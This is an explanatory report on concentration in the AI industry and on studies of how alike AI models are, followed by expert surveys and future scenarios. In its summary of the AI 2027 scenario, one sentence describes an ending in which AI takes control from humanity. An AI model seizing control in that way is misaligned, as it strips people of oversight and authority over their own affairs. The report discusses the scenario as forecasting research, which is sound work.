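Applications are the hardest layer to measure. OpenAI had around one billion users in 2026, while Google and Meta build AI into search engines and social networks that people already use. A count of chatbot subscriptions would miss most of this use, as well as open-weight models that companies run on their own computers.

Starting a company in this layer is much easier than training a leading model, and it is getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about $300 to have a model answer a thousand questions from a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy. Less than 18 months later, it cost 40 cents.

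Lower costs for using AI models help a small company that wants to build a medical or teaching tool, but they do much less for one that wants to compete with OpenAI by training its own. Even a successful application often runs on a large developer's model, and the developer can raise its prices or launch a competing product.

Market positions in this layer can also change quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic is one of a small group of well-funded companies, so its growth is better evidence of competition within that group than of an opening for newcomers.

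### Barriers to new developers

The biggest barrier to building advanced AI is money. One of the largest data centres, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, has capital costs of about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. Renting chips lets a developer start smaller, but chips have been scarce, and their hourly price rose by about 30% in early 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that the combined capital spending of even the five big data-centre owners was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

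Leading companies may also be further ahead than public rankings suggest, because they do not release some of their best models. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released, as Retraction Watch reported. A six-month gap between companies' released models could therefore hide a longer gap between their best internal ones. If a company uses an unreleased model to speed up its own research, its competitors cannot get the same benefit by renting or copying the model.

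US export rules keep many advanced chips out of China, home of several of the most important open-weight developers. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. Smuggling has reduced the effect of these rules, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. A rule that took effect in November 2026 also restricts Chinese companies' access to chips in foreign data centres, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

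Export rules currently make it harder for Chinese developers to train competitive models, but they could increase variety in the long run. The rules cut Huawei off from TSMC, so its chips now come through a separate manufacturing chain, which may become a real alternative.

### The AI Pluralism Index

Rashid Mushkani's AI Pluralism Index measures how open a developer's governance is to the people its systems affect. Developers earn credit only for practices that leave public evidence, so promising in a press release to listen to users earns nothing. An advisory board can earn a full point if its members come from several regions of the world, but only half a point if they all come from one country.

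Evidence is often missing, so *Measuring What Matters* defines three scores. The lowest counts every unknown indicator as 0, the highest counts it as 1, and the middle one ignores it. Suppose that a company has ten indicators, and that the four with evidence average 0.5. Its scores would be

- lowest: (4 × 0.5 + 6 × 0) / 10 = 0.2
- known indicators only: 0.5
- highest: (4 × 0.5 + 6 × 1) / 10 = 0.8

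Mushkani recommends the lowest score to organisations that are deciding which AI system to buy, since it rewards only what a developer has documented.

In the pilot, which covered evidence up to September 2025, OpenAI scored highest on known indicators with 0.32, followed by Anthropic with 0.20. Google DeepMind, Mistral and Stability AI scored between 0.15 and 0.17, and Meta and Alibaba scored about 0.14. These are all low scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

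The ranking is very uncertain, because the pilot found evidence for only about 40% of OpenAI's indicators, and the median for all producers was about 18%. If the gaps were spread evenly across the four parts of the index, OpenAI's true score could be between 0.13 and 0.73, and a producer that scored 0.14 with the median amount of evidence could have a true score between 0.03 and 0.85.

OpenAI and Anthropic also had the most evidence, so high scores may partly reflect how many documents a company publishes. BigScience, an international research collaboration that built an open multilingual model, scored only about 0.14. Mushkani acknowledges that the index underrepresents community projects, many of which are short-lived or no longer active.

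A company can have open governance and still have a large market share. OpenAI had the highest score on the index and probably also used the most computing power. Companies do get some credit on the index for practices that limit their power, such as letting customers take their data elsewhere.

### Firms and methods

If a court split Nvidia into two equal companies, the HHI for chip designers would fall from about 4,800 to 2,700, but the two companies would start out selling the same chips. Similarly, the five AI developers in the table above have an HHI of about 2,200 among themselves, measured by the computing power they use. It would be close to 10,000 if they were grouped by broad technical method, because they all rely on large neural networks.

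Outsiders know little about the finer differences between leading AI developers' methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose their training code, the size of their datasets or the number of weights in their models. According to Fudan University's summary of Stanford's report, 80 of the 95 notable models released in 2025 came without training code, and only four were fully open source. Researchers therefore have to compare the leading models' answers to learn how alike the models are.

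## Experiments on how alike AI systems are

To find out how much variety additional AI developers bring, researchers have asked dozens or hundreds of models the same questions and compared the answers.

### Open-ended questions

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared language models on questions with many good answers. The researchers took real messages to a chatbot and used GPT-4o to pick out about 26,000 that had no single correct response. More than half asked for creative writing, and about 15% asked for ideas. The researchers put 100 of these questions to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. Each model answered every question 50 times, with settings that made its word choice fairly random.

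To compare the answers, they used an embedding model, as Hao and colleagues did with scientific papers. An embedding model places texts with similar meanings close together. Identical answers have a similarity score of 1, and answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same question 50 times, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

Different models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from China, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in an advertisement for phone cases. For each question, Jiang and colleagues looked at the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250. These came from about eight models on average, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if every model had its own distinctive answer.

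People also rated some of the answers, and each answer or pair of answers received 25 ratings. They often disagreed about which of two answers was better. Reward models, which score answers during post-training, matched the average human rating less well when people disagreed or when the answers were about equally good. If a reward model consistently scores one of several equally good answers higher, training will push a language model towards that one. This could explain some of the repetition, as could shared training data, but Jiang and colleagues did not test the causes.

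Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a similarity of 0.8 means less than it seems to. Any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they score as more similar than answers to unrelated questions. A fairer comparison uses pairs of answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20–32% scored above 0.8.

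In one of the original tests, the corresponding figure was 61.2%, so some convergence remains. The comparison is rough because the 61.2% seems to come from averages within single models' answers, while the 20–32% describes individual pairs from many models. Jiang and colleagues now describe their comparison with unrelated questions as "not a matched baseline".

The two teams also disagree about the original study's best-known example, in which models wrote a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported two clusters of answers, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues classified 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models and found that 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. The rest used many different metaphors, each of them rare. Newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI still mentioned a river in 80% of answers. However, time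 was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer's team tried, and people have compared it to a river since ancient Greece. Neither team measured how often human writers would make the same comparison.

### Shared mistakes

It does little harm if every chatbot often uses the same metaphor, but shared mistakes are more serious, especially when people use one model to check another.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. It excluded agreement on correct answers because that isn't a fault. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must give the same correct answer to at least 80% of questions, however differently they work.

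| Source of the answers | Models | Same answer when both were wrong | Expected from random guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

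On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company, and about 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. This suggests that different developers and designs do add some variety. On Helm, though, a shared company added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Two models of average accuracy from different companies agreed on about 60% of their shared errors. For two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts

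60.2 + 5.5 + 5.4 + 2.6 = 73.7%.

A new company that builds an excellent model may therefore add less variety than one that builds a mediocre model. But better models might agree more because their remaining mistakes are on harder questions, where one wrong answer is especially tempting. If the answer key is wrong, good models will also agree on correct answers that are marked wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. They did not compare the models with human experts, who may fall for the same tempting answers. The newest models they name date from 2024.

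Shared errors make it harder to use one model to grade another. When Kim and colleagues tried this, the grader overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it made the same mistakes. The overestimate was often especially large for models from the grader's own company.

### When employers share an algorithm

A shared algorithm can make decisions worse even if it makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two employers who each hire one person from the same pool. Each employer can use its own human assessor or an algorithm that gives both employers the same ranking of candidates.

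Suppose Ann would be worth 10 to an employer, Bob 1 and Carl nothing. An assessment either ranks the three correctly or wrongly puts Ann last. Each human assessor puts Ann last 20% of the time, independently of the other. The algorithm does so only 10% of the time, but then every employer who uses it gets the same wrong ranking. The employers hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

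If both employers use human assessors, Ann goes without a job only when both overlook her, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If both use the algorithm, it happens 10% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person that an employer hires:

| Employer's own method | Other employer uses a human | Other employer uses the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 5.30 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 5.85 | 5.00 |

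Each employer does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both choose it and get 5.00. Each would have got 5.30 if both had used human assessors.

The result depends on the algorithm being better than a human, but not too much better. If it overlooked Ann less than 4% of the time, both employers would gain from sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan's general proof also requires two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. The employer who hires second must also do better when the first employer's ranking is less accurate. Some common models of ranking errors meet these conditions, but under the Plackett-Luce model, sharing an algorithm does no harm.

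The losses can also be small. In one of their examples, employers lose about 4% by sharing the algorithm. In another, with three employers and four candidates, each employer's average falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Much worse cases can be constructed, in which hiring goes from profitable to unprofitable overall. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a hiring market where employers receive advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there.

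Applicants also have reasons to worry about employers sharing an algorithm. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real CVs and job descriptions, in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When the employers used a variety of language models, about 20% of applicants got none. With a single model and the same job description, 75% would get none, because every employer would interview the same people. Some applicants may deserve to be rejected everywhere, but when every employer uses the same model, no applicant gets a second assessment.

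A second simulation went beyond interviews to job offers. Each applicant could take only one job, and employers made offers until they had filled their vacancies. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked more when all employers used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. Employers hired the best people when they used recent models from different companies. Those models had more similar errors than a random selection of models, but they were also more accurate, which helped employers more than extra variety would have.

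### Models that learn from their users

These experiments measure similarity at one moment. Lock-in would require the similarity to persist, which might happen if models learn from users who have learned from models. Qiu and colleagues described this loop in a mathematical model and also simulated it with language models. They had GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 people with opinions taken from an online debating forum, on subjects such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, an adviser read everyone's opinion and announced a combined view. The simulated people then revised their opinions, following instructions about how far to trust the adviser.

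The group's opinions converged on all four subjects. On a scale from 0 to 1, they ended near 0.1 or 0.9, even when the group had started divided. The pattern held across eight runs with different subjects or starting opinions.

This shows that the loop can occur in ordinary language as well as in equations. It is weak evidence about people, because one model played everyone, including the adviser. The simulated people may have converged only because that model tends to defer to an authority it has been told to trust. They also got no news about the subject and talked only to the adviser.

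Qiu and colleagues' evidence that diversity fell in real use comes from about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with GPT models on a website over a year. They extracted the concepts from users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They counted diversity as high if two randomly chosen concepts were usually far apart in the tree. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics and religion, and checked whether the trend in diversity changed when the website switched to a new version of GPT.

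Qiu and colleagues found that the trend in their main measure of diversity turned downwards at all three of the switches they studied. The overall trends were less consistent, as diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. They also followed the most active 1% of users, to check that the results did not just come from different people joining the site. The estimated effect of updates on diversity was negative on all six measures, but it was statistically significant on only two and narrowly missed the usual threshold on the main one.

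Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that other events around the same dates could have affected the trend. A narrower range of concepts also doesn't show that anybody changed their mind. People might ask a chatbot about fewer political subjects because they have started to use it for something else. To test the feedback loop directly, researchers would need to know what users believed before and after, and whether the new version had learned from those beliefs. One year is too short to tell whether a drop in diversity will last.

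### Topics that disappear after training

Post-training is one stage at which models lose variety. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) studied which topics disappear by comparing eight families of open-weight models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, before and after post-training. Each model answered 64 versions of a question about the best way to tackle climate change, 50 times per version. The researchers then sorted the solutions into 48 topics.

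After post-training, models mentioned renewable energy much more often, but mentioned social and political change, alternative economic systems and nuclear power less often. Peter and colleagues describe renewable energy as almost 50 times more likely to appear in the larger post-trained models than in smaller models without post-training. But their calculation shows that the odds, not the probability, were about 45 times higher. If a model mentions a topic in 10% of its answers, the odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 45 gives odds of 5 to 1, or a probability of about 83%, so the topic would appear about eight times as often.

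The same thing happened with questions about poverty and homelessness. Post-trained models were more likely to suggest retraining workers or a universal basic income and less likely to suggest reforms to pensions or the rules for landlords.

Some of this narrowing is reasonable. The questions asked for the "best" or "most promising" solutions, often in a one-sentence answer, and renewable energy is a good answer. Before post-training, a model merely continues a text, so part of its variety comes from rambling. Peter and colleagues tried to remove irrelevant material, but they acknowledge that their method can't show whether the topics that disappeared were good ones. One person who gets a standard answer may lose very little, but if millions get the same answer, fewer will hear about less popular solutions and investigate whether they work.

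The list of missing topics also changed between generations of models. Newer models, including Claude Haiku and Grok 4.1 Fast, mentioned nuclear power much more often than the post-trained open-weight models, but were even less likely to mention alternative economic systems.

### Research ideas from people and models

If AI researchers use models to choose their next project, similarities between models could narrow the range of research the field pursues. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, tested this with 11,683 papers from leading machine-learning conferences and *Nature Communications*. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier ones that had probably inspired it. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of these earlier papers and asked each for a new idea. One of them, GPT-5.4-mini, then classified all the ideas,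 including its own, by why the research was needed and how it would be done.

| Type of idea | Human papers | Range across nine models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Need to connect separate areas of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method that combines or unifies existing work | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |

Human researchers spread their ideas more evenly across the categories than the models did. In a closer comparison with two of the models, 9.1% of human ideas proposed replacing one part of an existing method, compared with 0.9% of the models' ideas. The two models came from different companies, but when given the same earlier papers, they produced ideas that resembled each other more than either model's ideas resembled the human ones.

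The task may have encouraged models to combine things by showing them several papers and asking for gaps across the whole set, but Chen and colleagues found the same preference when they changed the wording. The human ideas also came from thousands of research teams, while each set of AI ideas came from a single model. The comparison is therefore unfair as a test of creativity, since one scientist writing 11,683 proposals would become repetitive too. It is still the right comparison if thousands of teams start asking the same model what to study.

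Chen and colleagues also found that two models proposed a narrower range of ideas when they reasoned at length before answering. In one of them, the share of ideas about connecting separate work rose from 50% to 71%. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite effect. In that study, 26 models proposed hypotheses about puzzles from preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. Models that did not reason before answering gave similar hypotheses, but the hypotheses from those that did were about as diverse as those from human authors.

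Both results could be right, because Bao and colleagues measured differences in the meaning of the text, while Chen and colleagues counted types of idea. Hypotheses that ten unrelated proteins each cause a disease would be diverse in meaning but all be the same type of idea. Bao and colleagues did find that all the models neglected one type of hypothesis, that an expected effect does not exist. Human authors proposed such a hypothesis in only 0.8% of papers, and models did so far less often. In 90.6% of the papers where the human authors had proposed one, no model did.

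People can narrow research too. When scientists rated the AI hypotheses, they were more willing to pursue ones that resembled their own work, and they cared more about whether a hypothesis was likely to be true than whether it was new. So a model that offered a wider range of hypotheses might make less difference than its designers hoped.

### How easily variety returns

Users can recover some of the missing variety by wording their requests differently. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new ways of asking for a metaphor, such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. More answers were also impossible to classify, so some of the new variety may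 have been in style rather than ideas.

Peter and colleagues got a somewhat wider range of climate solutions by asking models to brainstorm before answering. ClimateGPT, a model trained for climate questions, stayed closer to the range that models had before post-training. They take this as support for having many specialised models, but they tested only one.

Some evidence also suggests that having several developers helps. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) studied ideas for new products and listed techniques that made models' ideas almost as diverse as people's. One was to pool ideas from different companies' models. Another was to give models different personas or constraints, which a user could do with a single company's model.

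If rewording a prompt restores variety, the model can still produce the alternatives and only its default answers have converged. This is a milder problem than being unable to produce them, and a developer could partly fix it by rewording users' requests automatically. But many people will never ask a chatbot for an unusual answer, so its defaults could still affect what they write and which projects they propose.

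Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports on a study of 5,700 confidential grant applications and 131,000 awards in the United States between 2021 and 2025. The study links the growing use of language models to more generic proposals that often repeat earlier projects. Applicants chose whether to use AI, so those with less original ideas may have been more likely to use it.

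A randomised experiment would give better evidence. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that changes the chatbot answers some people see, so that researchers can compare their later opinions with other people's. Studies of this kind also need people who answer without AI, and such people are becoming harder to find. Schaeffer and colleagues paid for a small set of human responses to compare with the models', but suspected that language models had written most of the supposedly human ones.

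## Which futures surveys and scenarios consider

Language models may narrow the research ideas that people consider, but experts favoured certain futures long before they could use these models. Surveys and scenarios give some idea of which AI futures experts take seriously. Most surveys are about when AI will reach human level, and most scenarios are about what happens if today's large models keep improving or stall.

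### Doubts about scaling

Many AI researchers have less faith in the dominant paradigm than its funding suggests. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research, and 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (AAAI, 2025). According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), 84% thought that neural networks alone would not be enough. When AAAI asked about priorities, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly.

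About two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly at universities, a fifth worked in corporate research, and more than half were in North America. They were not a random sample of the field. AAAI has over 8,000 members, so 475 people would be at most about 6% of its membership. University researchers can't afford the largest training runs, so they have a reason to hope that other methods will matter. Company researchers have the opposite incentive, and a sample with more of them would not necessarily be more reliable.

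Smith (2025), in *Report on the future of AI research*, lists the report's 17 topics, one of which is "Diversity of AI Research Approaches". Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and several results that bear on the choice of methods come from small parts of the sample:

| Topic | Share who answered | Approximate number | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI reasoning | 55% | 261 | 62% thought human-level reasoning needs at least half symbolic techniques |
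| AI perception vs. reality | 36% | 171 | 74% thought hype drives the direction of AI research |
| Embodied AI | 31% | 147 | 75% thought embodiment, such as a robot's body, is important for future AI research |

The 74% who blamed hype were about 127 of the 475 respondents. The share of all respondents who held this view could be anywhere from 27%, if everyone who skipped the topic disagreed, to 91%, if they all agreed. The question, as given in AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality*, was also leading. It asked in what way the mismatch between perception and reality was hindering research, which invited people to assume that it was. In the same group, 87% wanted researchers to teach the public, including journalists and investors, about the diversity of AI techniques.

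The result on symbolic AI is hard to interpret because it is unclear what would make a system 50% symbolic. The percentage could refer to the system's code, its computing time or the share of its steps that follow explicit rules. A chatbot that writes a program and runs it already combines a neural network with a symbolic tool. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that most respondents thought "a heavy dose" of older AI would be necessary, but the question was too vague to support such a definite claim.

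Still, these answers suggest that researchers haven't forgotten the alternatives. Many seem to believe in other methods, even though the field works mostly on neural networks. Acemoglu's model would predict this if the alternatives are promising but unprofitable. The same thing would happen if researchers like these methods in principle but find that they don't work very well in practice.

In its *AI Action Plan RFI Response* (2025), AAAI advised the US government to fund "many different approaches, not just the most prominent or popular". It pointed out that neural networks and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) both received public money decades before computers were fast enough to make full use of them.

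### The survey after a year of progress

The 76% reflects opinion in early 2025, when the best models were much weaker than they are now. Later forecasts have also become outdated quickly. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and other experts, along with superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

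A model nearly reached one of the panel's later forecasts within weeks. METR, which tests AI models, measures how long a task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before a model's success rate drops below a given level. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the best model at the end of the year to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

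This progress makes the 76% a poor guide to what current approaches can achieve, but it doesn't prove the respondents wrong. AAAI asked them about AGI, and software is unusual in that a computer can often check the result by running tests. Developers have also trained models to reason for longer and connected them to more tools, including symbolic programs that check every step of a mathematical proof. Whether that counts as scaling up current approaches depends on how broadly one defines them. AAAI would need to repeat the survey to find out how many people have changed their minds.

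### An earlier survey of methods

Surveys rarely ask experts to choose between methods, but Müller and Bostrom did so in 2012 and 2013, as deep learning was taking off, for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They invited about 550 people, including participants in two sets of AI conferences, members of a Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited living AI authors. The 170 who replied could select any number of approaches that they thought might contribute most to building machines that can do most human jobs.

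| Approach | Share who chose it |
| --- | --- |
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms based on neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods that are still completely unknown | 32.5% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |

These are eight of the 17 options, and the average respondent chose between four and five. Neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets, which have since become the three main ingredients of the dominant paradigm, each had substantial support, but none was the most popular choice. The experts sensibly spread their support across several approaches, but their answers would have been little help to a funder with enough money for only one.

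The answers also depended on whom the researchers asked. None of the most-cited authors chose whole brain emulation (a detailed computer simulation of a brain), but 46% of respondents from conferences on artificial general intelligence did. Müller and Bostrom included the question mainly to make respondents think about what human-level AI would involve before predicting its date, and they attached little significance to the particular options.

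### Forecasts of dates and outcomes

AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about when AI will reach human level, how fast it will improve and how good or bad the consequences will be. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of the project's 2024 survey under the headline "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The respondents had all published at leading AI conferences or journals, but they answered before the AAAI survey came out, so their views are even older.

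The wording of such questions can greatly change the answers. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers gave a combined 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and the same chance that every occupation would be fully automated by 2116. A machine that could do every task better than a person could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap shows how loosely people hold these opinions. Part of the gap might reflect a future in which AI performs well but people keep their jobs, but we can't distinguish this from simple inconsistency using the survey.

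LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 defined AGI more precisely. A single commercially available system would have to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as their labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050. Someone who held both median views would see about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

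Under this definition, a thousand specialised systems that together did all the same work would not count, because no single system would meet the standard. The panel also forecast which factors might enable or block AGI by 2040. That is closer to a question about methods, but the assumed goal is still one general system.

The same survey used the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 in 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. Among experts who answered both this survey and the summer 2025 one, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The scale measures the size of AI's effect on society, so AI could be at the same level in a world where three companies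 own everything as in one where thousands of cooperatives do.

About 58% of the experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. However, 68% of the experts expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers later forecasts of catastrophes, cybercrime and the decline of democracies. Its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers possible benefits of rapid progress, such as a 10-year rise in life expectancy.

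LEAP has also asked its experts about whole scenarios, though it labelled them only by pace, as "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress. In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert gave this a 23% chance. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), objects that the question asked what percentage of panellists would choose each label at the end of 2030. An answer of 23 could therefore come from an expert who was certain that exactly 23% would choose "rapid", or from one who saw a 23% chance that everybody would choose it and a 77% chance that nobody would.

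In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether a public debate "dominated by a few powerful voices" reflected researchers' opinions. Medians can also hide the range of opinion. A median of 2050 could mean that everyone expects 2050, or that a third of the panel expects 2030, another third 2050 and the rest 2070. Murphy and colleagues do report this kind of disagreement. It accounted for about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

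At least one survey has asked who will hold power. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts, and almost 70% expected the leading AI companies to be the most powerful non-state actors by 2035. This comes closer to describing a world with AI, but it leaves open how many such companies there will be and whether they will all use the same method.

### How scenario writers choose futures

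A scenario can give much more information about an AI world than a date can, but someone has to choose a few futures from a very large number. Morphological analysis is one systematic way to choose them. Analysts list the main uncertainties, give each one several possible values, discard contradictory combinations, and develop a few of the rest into stories.

The British government's *AI 2030 Scenarios*, from its Government Office for Science, follows this general pattern. It has five uncertainties:

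- how capable AI becomes
- who owns it and who can get access to it
- how safe it is
- how widely people use it and for what
- how countries compete or cooperate

If each of the five uncertainties had three possible values, there would be 3⁵ = 243 possible futures. Analysts could check which pairs of values can't occur together instead of examining every future individually. This would take 90 comparisons, because there are ten pairs of uncertainties and nine combinations of values for each pair. Ruling out one pair of values, such as extremely capable AI that goes almost unused, would remove 27 of the 243 futures.

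The British study produced five scenarios. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", powerful open-source models cause serious accidents and misuse. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", technology companies control capable but narrow systems, and automation provokes a public backlash. "AI 'Wild West'" has many moderately capable systems, some in the hands of criminals and authoritarian states. In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", highly general systems spread quickly through the economy, though nobody can test them fully. In "AI Disappoints", progress is slow and investors lose interest.

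Morphological analysis makes the choice of futures more transparent, but it can only combine the uncertainties on the original list, and technical method is not one of the five. AI's capability varies across these scenarios, but the analysts had no reason to ask whether the same capability would have different effects if it came from a different kind of system.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, also describes five futures: a take-off in AI capabilities, dominance by big AI companies, an arms race, international diplomacy and a plateau. They differ mainly in how quickly AI improves and how companies and governments respond.

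AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and other forecasters, tries to describe one likely future in detail, month by month. The forecasters extrapolated trends in computing power and AI abilities, ran exercises in which people played the companies and governments involved, and repeatedly asked what would happen next. In the story, an American company uses AI agents to speed up its own research while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. In one ending, the race continues and AI takes control from humanity. In the other, the company slows down to make its systems safer, and a small group of Americans ends up with enormous power.

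The Computing Community Consortium, an American body that promotes long-term computing research, started from the methods. For its *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025), a task force held discussions with researchers at AAAI's annual conference and elsewhere, then wrote up its own conclusions. The paper's futures include groups of specialised AI systems that work together, AI that complements human thinking, and AI that uses quantum computers. It describes the current paradigm as 15 years old and "not the endpoint". Since the task force recruited some participants at AAAI's conference, its conclusions and AAAI's survey are not fully independent evidence that the field wants alternatives.

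### Which AI worlds are missing

The table compares the four studies on the six dimensions of an AI world. The studies do not use these dimensions, so the entries are an interpretation of what each one emphasises.

| Dimension | British government | Centre for Future Generations | AI 2027 | Computing Community Consortium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical method | Not a separate uncertainty | Mainly whether progress continues | Large neural networks | Several alternatives |
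| Generality | From narrow tools to highly general systems | From useful tools to AI beyond human level | Highly general systems | Includes groups of specialised systems |
| Autonomy | Varies | Varies | Agents that do AI research | Includes AI that supports human thinking |
| Ownership | Companies, states and users of open-source models | Large companies and governments | A leading American company and a Chinese rival | Focus on universities and public research funding |
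| Geography | Global competition or cooperation | Competition or cooperation between major powers | The United States and China | Mainly American research |
| Purpose | Automation, public services and crime | Economic and strategic advantage | Faster AI research, then economic and military power | Solving complex problems and supporting people |

The three studies of AI's effects on society repeatedly describe a future in which a few companies or governments control very capable general systems and use them to gain an economic or military advantage. The usual alternative is that AI progress stalls. The "AI Disappoints" scenario does include useful specialised tools, for instance in healthcare, but only as what remains after more ambitious plans fail. A society that built excellent specialised tools because it preferred them would be quite different, and might spend just as much on AI.

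Some scenarios include many developers, but most of these describe dangerous worlds. In the two British scenarios where control of AI is most dispersed, criminals and careless users cause much of the trouble. These are realistic risks, since anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. But the study has no scenario in which many independent developers build strong AI and it goes well, so readers can't compare a good outcome with the bad ones.

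The Computing Community Consortium differs most from the other three. It considers several methods but says much less about who would control the results, while the others consider many arrangements of power but hardly vary the method. If a new design matched today's best models for a thousandth of the training cost, hundreds of universities, hospitals and small countries could build their own. New companies could compete more easily, export rules on chips would be harder to enforce, and dangerous abilities might be harder to keep from people who would misuse them. To work out whether such a world would be better, someone would have to combine the two kinds of study.

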